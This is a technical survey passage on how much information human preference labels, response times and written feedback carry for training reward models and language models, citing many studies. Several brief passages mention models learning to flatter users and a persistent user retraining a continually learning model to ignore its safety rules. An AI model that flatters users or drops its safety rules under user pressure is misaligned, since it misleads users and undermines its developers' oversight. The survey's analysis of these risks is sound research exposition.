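A real comparison carries less than 1 bit because people make mistakes. Researchers usually can't count the mistakes directly, since nobody has an answer key, but they can measure how often two evaluators agree. Suppose each evaluator is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

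A = p² + (1 − p)²

If evaluators are right more often than not, solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Suppose two evaluators agree 73% of the time. Then √(2 × 0.73 − 1) = 0.68, and p = 0.84. A messenger who is wrong 16% of the time leaves 0.64 bits of uncertainty about a fair coin, so each label carries 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 bits. Other agreement rates give:

| Agreement | Accuracy of each evaluator | Bits per label |
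|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 57.6% | 69% | 0.11 |
| 71.4% | 83% | 0.34 |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.70 |

The 71.4% comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), in which three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. The experts agreed more on law and regulation than on the arts. If both answers were equally common within each topic, a label carried about 0.40 bits on law and 0.27 on the arts.

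The 57.6% comes from *AttuneBench* (2026), in which three people compared replies in emotional conversations. Two of them agreed only 49.1% of the time. The formula has no solution for a rate below 50%, because two people aiming at the same right answer and making independent mistakes should agree at least half the time. The 49.1% could be due to chance, or the two may have wanted different things.

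### How far to trust the 0.36 bits

The calculation assumes that every pair has a right answer, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, that all evaluators are equally accurate on all pairs, and that their mistakes are independent.

The second assumption fits the research reports well. The experts' agreement there was 0.428 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. An agreement rate of 71.4% gives this value if both answers are equally common.

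Equal accuracy on every pair is much less realistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons of replies three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time, rising to 73.9% when they had originally called it "much better" and falling to 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". People often disagree with themselves, so disagreement between evaluators is not always a difference in taste.

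The same agreement rate can correspond to very different amounts of information. Suppose that evaluators are always right on 46% of pairs and guess on the other 54%. They still agree 73% of the time, because 0.46 + 0.54 × ½ = 0.73, but their average accuracy is now 73% rather than 84%. A label carries 0.46 bits on average if the algorithm can tell which pairs are easy, and only 0.16 bits if it can't.

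Shared mistakes can make the estimate far too high. Two evaluators who always choose the longer reply agree every time, so the formula gives 1 bit per label, but their labels carry no information about quality if length is unrelated to it. Real differences in taste can make the estimate too low, because two people who want different things may each answer perfectly and the formula still counts their disagreements as mistakes. The 0.36-bit figure is best read as a rough estimate for evaluators who share a goal and make mostly random errors.

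### Bits per second

A question that carries more information usually takes longer to answer. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed people as they judged whether words were positive or negative. Some questions asked them to pick the most positive word from a list and label it. Others asked them to rank all the words and mark where the positive ones ended. With four words, there are 24 possible orders and five places for the mark, which makes 120 answers, or 6.9 bits. (The paper's own table lists 4.3 bits, which does not match its formula.)

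The researchers then simulated annotators, using published ratings of words, and counted how many answers an algorithm needed to classify words with 75% accuracy. Multiplying by the average response times gives the total time:

| Question | Most bits | Seconds | Most bits per second | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 0.23 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 0.46 | 468 | 51 minutes |
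| Rank four words and mark the positive ones | 6.9 | 17.3 | 0.40 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed 85% fewer answers than labelling, but it took slightly longer than picking one word. The best number of words also depended on the question. The researchers estimated that people picking one word convey the most information per second when they choose from three. With ten words, each answer is more informative, but not by enough to offset the extra reading time. Rankings had the highest estimated rate with ten words, the longest list the researchers considered.

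These results are for single words, which people can read at a glance. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to compare two clips, so their judgements carried at most 0.2 to 0.33 bits per second. Replies from language models take much longer to read. If a comparison takes a minute and carries 0.36 bits, the evaluator supplies 0.006 bits per second, or about 22 bits per hour. At that rate, an evaluator would need more than two and a half days of non-stop work to supply 1,426 bits, the upper limit for the backflip.

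### Learning how strong a preference is

A comparison gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. Knowing the strength can be useful even when the aim is only to predict choices. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, we can infer without asking that they probably prefer B to C.

The evaluator's response time is one possible clue to how strong a preference is, because people tend to choose faster when it is strong. Suppose someone always prefers A to B and always prefers A to C, but takes one second for the first choice and three for the second. The choices alone don't show whether B or C is worse, but the times suggest that B is.

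*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) estimated people's preferences significantly better by combining their choices with response times than by using choices alone. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) developed a training loss that also combines the two, designed so that small errors in modelling the response times do not bias the learned reward.

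Response times are hard to compare between people, since some read faster than others. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore used only the order of the times within a group, such as all the answers from one annotator. Their method works as follows:

1. It sorts the comparisons in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest, for example by treating the fastest answer as the strongest.
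2. It places an imaginary comparison with a reward difference of zero at the end of the list.
3. It trains the reward model to predict reward differences that follow this order. The preferred reply in every real comparison should then score higher than the other one, and by more if the preference was stronger.

If a group contains only one comparison, the method becomes ordinary Bradley-Terry training. In simulations with artificial response times, it needed 61–83% as much data to match ordinary training.

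Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on MultiPref, a collection of human comparisons of language-model replies with four annotations for each pair. They measured the reward models on a separate benchmark called RewardBench 2:

| Clue to the strength of preference | Result compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the four annotators | 3.0 points better |
| Strength stated by the annotator ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
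| Response time | No benefit |

The annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their answers, which probably obscured the link between response time and preference strength. Asking people directly how strongly they preferred an option helped little, perhaps because such reports are noisy.

When the method used agreement between annotators as the clue, it matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. This saves human time if several judgements per pair are already available or are worth collecting for another reason. Otherwise, each pair needs four judgements instead of one, so using 70 pairs in place of 100 raises the number of judgements from 100 to 280.

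### How many labels it takes to identify a goal

Suppose an agent has to find out which of 1,048,576 possible goals its owner has in mind, and all are equally likely. That number is 2²⁰, so the agent needs 20 bits. If the owner never made mistakes, 20 questions would be enough, provided each one split the remaining goals in half. With labels that carry 0.36 bits, the minimum is

20 / 0.36 ≈ 55.6

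so the agent needs at least 56 labels. No choice of questions can reduce this number, because 55 labels can't carry 20 bits.

The minimum is hard to reach. The obvious approach is to ask each of the 20 questions several times and take the majority answer. If evaluators are right 84% of the time, asking each question 13 times would give the right answer to all 20 about 96% of the time. That takes 260 labels, nearly five times the minimum. Questions that don't split the goals evenly would raise the number further.

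The agent may not need to identify the goal exactly. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam et al., 2022) describes agents that aim for a good enough target because it takes less information to find. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the fewest bits needed to keep the average loss below a chosen level. Suppose the goals in the example fall into 1,024 groups of equal size, and one policy works well for every goal in a group. Finding the right group takes 10 bits, so the minimum drops from 56 labels to 28.

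### Cao's lower bound

*The Alignment Bottleneck* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from similar mathematics. Cao's channel has two stages, and C is the most information about the goal that can pass through the narrower one.

Cao imagines a list of M equally likely goals, each with its own suitable action. An action that suits one goal does badly for all the others. The agent has to work out the goal from the signal, and Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often it can succeed. The argument has three steps:

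1. Before the signal arrives, the agent's uncertainty about the goal is log₂ M bits. The signal removes at most C of them, so at least log₂ M − C bits remain.
2. Suppose the agent makes its best guess and is wrong with probability P. Someone who wanted to correct it would need at most 1 bit to tell it whether it was right. If it was wrong, they would need at most another log₂ M bits to tell it the goal. On average, this comes to no more than 1 + P × log₂ M bits.
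3. This correction would remove all the remaining uncertainty, so 1 + P × log₂ M must be at least log₂ M − C. Rearranging gives

P ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 2²⁰ goals and C = 0.36 bits, the agent must guess wrong at least 93% of the time (1 − 1.36/20). Cao multiplies the minimum error rate by the smallest loss a wrong guess can cause.

The formula does not include the number of training labels, so Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't bring the error below this floor. Cao also concludes that agents serving people with more complex values need a channel with more capacity. Once the agent has learned all it can from the useful signal, further training can only fit quirks of the channel, which Cao suggests may help explain why language models flatter their users.

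Cao also derives an upper limit on the error, which is the error on the training data plus an allowance for overfitting. The channel's capacity caps the expected size of this allowance. The cap doesn't shrink to zero as labels accumulate, because the information they might carry grows as fast as their number. At 0.36 bits per label, the cap never falls below about 35 percentage points. Since this is only an upper limit, it doesn't show that any error has to remain.

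### Whether more labels can lower the floor

In Cao's proof, the agent gets one signal about each goal, and even in a whole dataset, every label comes with a new, independently drawn goal. A thousand labels are like a thousand strangers each answering one yes-or-no question about their own wishes. The first 999 answers give no information about what the last stranger wants, so adding labels doesn't lower the floor.

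This describes an assistant that meets each user once and receives a single press of a button. It does not describe Hopper's backflip, where all 900 comparisons concerned the same goal. If n labels are about one goal and their errors are independent, they can carry up to n × C bits between them. The floor becomes

P ≥ 1 − (n × C + 1) / log₂ M

and it falls with every label.

The result changes again if all the labels depend on the same inner judgement. Suppose the owner of a household robot has misunderstood something about the task, or can't see part of what the robot does, so that only 10 of the 20 bits survive in the owner's judgement. Every label is a report on that judgement. More reports can make the agent certain about what the owner thinks, but they can't restore the 10 bits that the owner's judgement never contained:

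| Labels about the goal | Minimum error, independent mistakes | Minimum error, one judgement that preserves 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 10 | 77% | 77% |
| 25 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 45% |
| 100 | 0% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 45% |

A minimum of 0% means only that this argument no longer rules out an agent that makes no mistakes. The minimum reaches zero at 53 labels, slightly fewer than the 56 in the counting argument, because this form of Fano's inequality is weaker by one bit.

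The 45% is also optimistic. If the owner's judgement lumps the goals into groups of 1,024, the agent can find the right group but has to guess within it, and will be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. Guessing does little harm if the goals in a group all call for nearly the same behaviour, but it does more harm the more they differ.

Cao's claim about adding labels is therefore too strong in general, but it holds for errors that all the labels share. Reducing those errors requires a different evaluator, who might know the subject better, or a different question, which might reveal the mistake.

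## Feedback in written language

An agent can learn from a score or a comparison how good its behaviour was, but it has to work out the reason for itself. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who reads fantasy and adventure books. One recommendation system suggests books on finance, and another suggests fantasy books the person has already read. Both may get the same low score, although the first system should change genre and the second should keep the genre and change the titles. A written comment such as "I've read these already" would give the second system the reason for its low score.

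An evaluator can use a sentence to point out where things went wrong, name the rule the agent broke or describe what it should have done. But words are harder to interpret than a button press, because the agent has to work out what they refer to and then use them to change its policy.

### How people teach in words

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied how people teach when they can write whatever they like. They had 104 pairs of people, each with a teacher and a learner, play a game with ten levels. In each level, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, some of which added points and some of which subtracted them. Only the teacher could see the shapes' values. After each level, the teacher could send the learner as many chat messages as they wanted.

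The messages took three forms:

| Form | Example | Share of episodes | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | 63% | What the learner just did |
| Descriptive | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | 34% | Features of the task |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | 6% | What the learner could have done |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some teachers used several forms in one episode.

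Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise and criticism as the learner improved. When learners did badly on the sixth level, descriptions became more common again. This makes sense because a description is useful even if the learner has not yet done anything right, while praise can only confirm what the learner has already tried. Imperative messages were probably rare because it is easier to name the valuable shapes than to specify the best route.

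### From words to a reward function

Sumers and colleagues then built a system that learns from such messages. It assumes that each kind of object has a fixed value, and it estimates these values as follows:

1. It splits the messages at punctuation marks and uses a standard program to measure how positive or negative each piece is. This gives a number ζ, the sentiment.
2. It classifies the piece as evaluative, descriptive or imperative, which determines the objects it refers to. For a description, these are the objects mentioned. For an imperative message, they are the objects in the corner that the teacher named. For praise or criticism, they are the objects the learner just collected.
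3. It lists the share of each kind of object in a vector f, and adjusts its estimated values w so that they explain the sentiment:

   ζ ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

The system starts with an estimate of 0 for every kind of object. These estimates are quite uncertain, with a variance of 25, compared with ½ for the noise in each message. If the teacher writes that light-blue squares are valuable, with a sentiment of +13, the estimate for light-blue squares rises to 12.7 and the others stay at 0.

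Praise is less precise. Suppose the learner has collected three pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", with a sentiment of +17. The learner's estimates rise to 19.8 for pink squares and 6.6 for yellow circles. If yellow circles in fact lose points, later messages have to correct the second estimate. A reward model can make a similar mistake when it learns to reward a stumble in a clip that people preferred.

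A second version of the system, which the researchers called pragmatic, also uses what people leave unsaid. Teachers often wrote just "pink circles", so this version treats a message without sentiment as positive. It also assumes that teachers mention what matters, so it lowers its estimates for objects a message does not refer to.

The researchers paired 148 new participants with one of three artificial learners. The third was a small neural network that had learned from the earlier games to predict the values directly from the messages and the learner's behaviour. The scores are averages over ten levels, as a percentage of the best possible score:

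| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Human, from the first experiment | 44.3% |
| Pragmatic version | 42.8% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Literal version | 34.7% |

The human learners had an advantage because they could also see their scores.

In a separate test on recorded messages, the pragmatic version reached 58.2% with descriptions alone, 50.4% with praise and criticism, and 31.7% with imperative messages. Descriptions taught it the most, although people used them only about half as often as praise and criticism. But the game suited descriptions, since colours and shapes are much easier to describe than what makes a backflip elegant.

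### Asking for the reason behind a choice

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, combined comparisons with reasons. They asked people which of two mushrooms was better, which was better on each feature (such as colour or smell), and which features had mattered for the choice. Like Sumers and colleagues, they assumed that anything a person did not mention was unimportant.

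Under this assumption, someone who prefers mushroom A because of its colour should still prefer it after the two mushrooms swap weights. The researchers therefore created a new training pair, with the same label, for every combination of unmentioned features that could be swapped. If the mushrooms differ in three such features, one answer yields 2³ − 1 = 7 extra pairs.

The study tested the method on 36 people in three groups of 12. Reward models trained on comparisons with reasons were more accurate than those trained on the same number of comparisons without reasons, especially when few features mattered. People who gave reasons did not take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration, though with such small groups the study could have missed a moderate difference.

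The researchers gave participants a scoring rule, so the participants knew which features counted. People who judge by their own taste may leave out a reason because it seems obvious or because they are not aware of it. Treating the features they don't mention as irrelevant would then train the reward model to ignore features that matter to them.

### Telling a robot how to change

Hirota and colleagues used requests for a change, such as "move farther from the stove". The person watches one trajectory and comments on it, instead of watching two and choosing one.

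The robot first has to learn what such sentences mean. The researchers collected pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differed from the first, whether or not anyone would like the difference. They trained one network to turn trajectories into vectors and another to do the same for sentences, so that adding a sentence's vector to the first trajectory's vector gives one that points in roughly the same direction as the second trajectory's.

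Suppose there are only two numbers, for speed and distance from the stove. The robot's trajectory is (0.5, 0.2) and "move farther from the stove" is (0, 1). Adding them gives (0.5, 1.2), an imaginary trajectory at the same speed but farther away. The reward model then learns from two kinds of comparison, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

- The person prefers the imaginary trajectory to the real one.
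- The person prefers it to the imaginary trajectories that other sentences would have produced. They could have asked the robot to slow down but asked for more distance, so distance probably matters more to them.

The second comparison applies Jeon and colleagues' idea that feedback is a choice from a set of options. In simulations, training on both kinds of feedback worked better than training on either alone.

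Ten people then tried the method on a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each gave 20 comments and 20 comparisons, and half of them started with comments. After every five answers, they rated the trajectory that the robot currently ranked highest. These ratings were significantly higher overall when the robot learned from comments. In a survey at the end, the average score for the comment method was 23.9% higher.

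Comments also took 11.3% less time than comparisons, even though people had to type them, because they only had to watch one trajectory. But more people found comparisons convenient:

| People who were satisfied with | Comments | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The robot could interpret only a small part of what people might say, because its training sentences covered only speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. If it could distinguish only "more" and "less" of each, a comment would carry at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, however the person worded it. "Slower, and further from the cup" would cause two problems, because the system expects one change per comment and was not trained on cups. Hirota and colleagues suggest using a language model to split up such comments. They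 also note that people say things like "Be careful around that stove", which do not specify a particular change.

### Attempt, critique and revision

A language model needs no special training to understand a comment, and it can often correct its reply straight away when someone points out a mistake. The difficulty is making the improvement last, because the next user who asks a similar question won't supply the comment.

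In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied written feedback using an exchange in which a model makes a first attempt, a critic comments on it, and the model writes a revision. A scoring rule or another model then rates both attempts. In these experiments, the critic was a language model with 235 billion parameters rather than a person, and the model it was teaching had 8 billion.

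Applying ordinary reinforcement learning to the whole exchange, with rewards for both the first attempt and the revision, mostly teaches the model to use critiques. When a revision succeeds, training makes it more likely after the same question, attempt and critique, but does not directly make that answer more likely after the question alone. The model can therefore become good at revising and still make the same mistakes on its first attempt.

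Song and colleagues tried two ways around this.

**Matching the revision.** The first method takes the revision and trains the model to produce it in response to the original question, as if the critique had never existed. How strongly it does so depends on how much better the revision is than the average first attempt:

A = (score of the revision) − (average score of the first attempts)

Suppose the model makes eight first attempts at a puzzle and two are right, so the average score is 0.25. A correct revision then gets a weight of +0.75 and an incorrect one gets −0.25.

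Reinforcement learning systems often compare an answer's reward with the average for answers of the same kind, which here would mean comparing revisions with revisions. But if all eight revisions are correct, each one's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. With a critic good enough to make 95% of revisions correct, this would happen in about two-thirds of such groups (0.95⁸ = 66%). If revisions are compared with first attempts instead, the model can keep learning from them until the first attempts are also correct.

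The researchers also had to decide whether to correct for the revision having come from a different prompt. The exact correction multiplies the weight by the ratio of the revision's probability without the critique to its probability with the critique. For a long reply, this ratio can be extremely small or large. If each of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) is 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000. Leaving out the correction introduces a bias, but it made training more stable and gave better results.

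**Predicting the critique.** The second method keeps the ordinary training on both attempts and also trains the model to predict the critic's response to its own attempt. This helps most when the model nearly always fails, because the scores then carry little information but every failure still comes with a critique to predict. A model trained this way can later criticise and revise its own work. In tests with up to five rounds of self-criticism and revision, the improvement levelled off after a few.

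The table shows how well the first attempt did after training, with no critique available. The first four rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last gives a score out of ten from a model acting as judge:

| Task | Before training | Reward for one attempt | Reward for both attempts | Matching the revision | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzle) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
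| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Rewarding both attempts usually did no better than ignoring the critiques, with Binary Matrix as the exception. The two new methods did much better on puzzles and stories but only slightly better on mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training problems.

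The content of the critique mattered, not just the second chance to answer. Training the model to match the revision worked considerably less well when the researchers replaced the critique with a sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. But the critic was almost thirty times the size of the model being trained, so it may have known how to solve the problem and given away part of the solution. The results therefore do not show what a model could learn from a person who can recognise a mistake but not fix it.

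Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that it also helps to say where the mistake is. They compared a critique of each step in the model's reasoning, again written by a model, with a complete reference solution and with a plain right-or-wrong reward. The critique beat the reference solution by 5.27 percentage points and the reward by 16.11. It changed the model's behaviour mainly at the steps where the reasoning had gone wrong.

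### Coaching instead of scoring

In many systems, a language model writes a detailed assessment of each reply before scoring it, but the training algorithm uses only the score. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the text. Its coach, also a language model, reads a reply along with a list of criteria and writes general advice for similar tasks, such as to use concrete details instead of vague praise in a travel guide.

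A copy of the model being trained, called the teacher, then receives this advice as part of its prompt. The training algorithm goes through the original reply token by token and compares the probabilities that the teacher and the model give to each possible next token. It adjusts the model, which doesn't see the advice, to match the teacher. After training, the model needs neither the coach nor the advice.

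The researchers compared this with reinforcement learning on scores from 1 to 10, using the same criteria and the same feedback model for both. These are the results on two benchmarks when each model served as its own judge or coach:

| Model | Test | Before training | Trained on scores | Trained on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Held-out user requests (score) | 78.1 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval (win rate) | 34.5% | 37.3% | 40.0% |
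| OLMo-3-7B | Held-out user requests (score) | 75.7 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | AlpacaEval (win rate) | 43.6% | 45.9% | 50.8% |

The coach was no more capable than its pupil, so these gains cannot come from a stronger critic, but a larger model, GPT-4o, wrote the criteria and graded the results. When GPT-4o coached Qwen3-8B, advice did better than scores on four of the five tests and slightly worse on AlpacaEval.

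### What the 17,600 bits measure

Ye and colleagues explain the advantage of advice partly by how much information it could hold. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while a comment of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 could carry

1,024 × log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17,600 bits

which is more than 5,000 times as much.

This is the number of bits needed to pick out one sequence from all possible sequences of 1,024 tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish. Real comments are far more predictable, and much of the information they contain concerns wording. Suppose a coach chooses among ten equally likely pieces of advice and can phrase each in a million equally likely ways. The coach's comment then contains 3.3 + 19.9 = 23.2 bits, but only 3.3 of them concern what the agent should do differently. Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their figure does not measure useful information,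 which could be much smaller.

A comment also can't convey information about the goal that is missing from its writer's judgement. The household robot's owner could now explain that the robot handled the mug gently but chose the wrong shelf. They still could not mention the chipped rim, because they had not seen it.

The researchers also tested different kinds of text, with a model of 1.7 billion parameters as the pupil and one of 4 billion as the coach. They measured the quality of replies to new user requests, and also how well the model followed instructions on a test unrelated to its training:

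| What the model learned from | Quality of replies | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.8 | 68.0% |
| A score from 1 to 10 | 67.7 | 67.6% |
| One of ten standard directives | 66.3 | 68.5% |
| The criteria alone | 68.1 | 65.6% |
| The full critique | 67.9 | 64.6% |
| General advice | 68.6 | 68.8% |

The number of bits in the feedback did not predict how well it worked. A choice among ten directives can carry as many bits as a score from 1 to 10, but the score worked better. The criteria are the same whatever the model replies, so they carry no information about the reply, yet they improved quality more than the score did. The full critique contained the coach's whole assessment but did worse than the advice drawn from it. Ye and colleagues think that the critique and the criteria made the teacher write more like a critic than like someone doing the task. Text helped when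 the teacher could act on it, and the number of bits does not measure that.

### Learning from users' follow-up messages

People already write a great deal of feedback when they use chatbots. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT:

| Type of message | Share |
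|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another try, with feedback or clarification | 26.5% |
| Another try, with nothing added | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

Chatbot users gave corrective feedback about twenty times as often as praise. Sumers and colleagues, by contrast, saw teachers use more praise and criticism as the learner improved. Chatbot users are not trying to teach anyone, so they usually have no reason to write when they are satisfied. Their feedback was also short, averaging 272 characters.

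Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory reply using the user's follow-up message. They then applied DPO to pairs of rewritten and original replies, along with a summary of what that user tended to like. In blind comparisons, ten people preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's 72.6% of the time.

How much of this came from the users' words is less clear. As a control, the researchers had the model write a new reply without seeing the feedback or its earlier attempt. A model acting as judge compared the results with ChatGPT's original replies:

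| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New replies written without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites based on the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Most of the improvement appeared without any feedback from users. Filtering was also essential because some users gave harmful feedback or contradicted their own earlier requests. Without an existing reward model to remove poor examples, training on the rewrites gained only 2.5 points in the comparison with ChatGPT.

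*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) similarly found that a strong model's rewrites based on users' feedback were not necessarily better than new replies from the same model. Training on the feedback improved results on MTBench, but not on a harder benchmark.

Benchmarks that use language models as judges may understate the value of users' comments. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) checked whether a revised reply had fixed the specific problem the user had complained about. Revisions made with real users' feedback did so 16–27% more often than revisions made without it. But a language model asked to pick the better reply often missed the correction and favoured general changes in style.

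Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from follow-up messages without rewriting anything. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The algorithm then shows the model the complaint along with the original question, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its earlier reply. The training signal for token i is

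Aᵢ = ln [probability after seeing the complaint / probability before]

Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 50% to 60% and lowers the probability of the next word, "water", from 60% to 3%. The signals are +0.18 and −3.0, so training barely changes the answer and strongly discourages the rest of the sentence. If the user instead changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing. Ambiguous messages therefore affect the model less than they would if each one were counted as praise or blame.

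The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, which other researchers had selected because they seemed to contain feedback. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 37.9% to 46.1% for one with 4 billion. The smaller model's score on hard mathematics and coding problems fell slightly, from 9.0% to 7.8%. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, the larger model still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7%, but it also did slightly worse on the hard problems.

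Unlike evaluators hired for a study, users have no instructions to follow and can want anything. A user who keeps arguing with a justified refusal writes much the same kind of message as one who corrects a real mistake, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot tell the two apart. Users can also encourage flattery through written feedback, as they can with a thumbs-up button. The researchers add that companies need users' consent to train on their conversations and should be open about doing so.

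The risk grows if a model keeps learning from each user. In tests with simulated users, the model adapted to a preferred writing style within about 50 exchanges, and when the preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new preference. A model that adapts this quickly could serve individual users well, but a persistent user could use the same process to train it to ignore its safety rules.

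## Choosing which behaviours to show the evaluator

A developer who pays evaluators can choose which behaviours they see, whereas chatbot users comment on whichever replies bother them. A poor choice wastes the evaluators' time, however carefully they answer. An agent can also produce far more pairs of behaviours than anyone could judge. Sixteen replies to one prompt, for example, make 120 pairs.

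### Expected information gain

A comparison gives no information about the evaluator's goal if the answer is predictable, as when one reply is sensible and the other is gibberish. An unpredictable answer is also uninformative if the evaluator would pick at random whatever their goal, as when two replies differ by a comma.

To recognise such pairs, an algorithm needs several guesses about the goal. It can get them from an ensemble, a group of reward models that all fit the labels collected so far but may differ elsewhere. For each pair, every model predicts the chance that the evaluator will prefer the first behaviour. The expected information gain is

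gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p. The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew which model was right, because evaluators don't answer perfectly reliably.

| Predicted chance that the first behaviour wins | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Uncertainty if the goal were known (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
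|---|---|---|---|
| 50% from every model | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% from every model | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 90% from half the models, 10% from the rest | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 70% from half the models, 30% from the rest | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The third pair is like the fair coin reported by a messenger who errs 10% of the time. The coin's outcome stands for which half of the ensemble is right, and the messenger's report stands for the evaluator's answer.

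Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used this formula to choose which questions a robot asks. A popular alternative, volume removal, picks the question whose answer should rule out the most possible goals. But it depends only on the average prediction, so it scores the first and third pairs in the table equally. The researchers proved that showing the person the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score under volume removal.

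In one example, a robot has to find out how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal would have it ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but hardly anyone could see the difference between the two speeds.

Fifteen people tried both methods in two simulated tasks, and twelve tried them with a real robot. They found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer in all three tasks. In the simulations, the researchers also showed participants the resulting behaviour, and participants preferred what the robot had learned from those questions.

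### Four ways to collect labels

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, found that choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty greatly reduced the number of queries needed. The language model itself stayed fixed in that work. Some of the same researchers at Google DeepMind then let it learn as the labels came in. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, using 200,000 training prompts and one comparison per prompt. They compared four methods:

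| Method | Source of the replies | Training | Pair sent for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after collecting all the labels | Random |
| Periodic | A model replaced every 25,600 labels | From scratch for each replacement | Random |
| Online | The current model | A small update after every 64 labels | Two of 16 replies, at random |
| Information-directed | The current model | A small update after every 64 labels | The most disputed pair among 16 replies |

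Periodic collection keeps the labelled text closer to what the model currently writes, and works better the more often the model is replaced. But each replacement requires retraining on all the labels collected so far, which soon takes a lot of compute. The online methods avoid this by adjusting the existing reward model and language model a little at a time.

All four methods train a separate reward model. The researchers also tried updating the language model directly from the choices, as DPO does. This worked somewhat better than offline training but clearly worse than their online method.

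### Finding the most disputed pair

The information-directed method repeats these steps:

1. The current language model writes 16 replies to each of 64 prompts. It picks each token at random from the five most likely, so the replies vary.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward heads scores every reply. A head is a small network that turns the large network's internal description of a reply into a score. The heads share one large network, so they add less than 5% to its size.
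3. For each of the 120 pairs, the algorithm calculates how much the heads' predictions of the winner vary. It sends the pair with the highest variance to the evaluator.
4. The 64 answers update the main reward model and all the heads.
5. The language model trains on the reward model's predictions.

Each head combines a small network whose random weights stay fixed and another that learns from the labels. The heads make similar predictions where there are many labels, because the learned network can compensate for the random one. With few labels, the random networks still affect the predictions, so the heads disagree.

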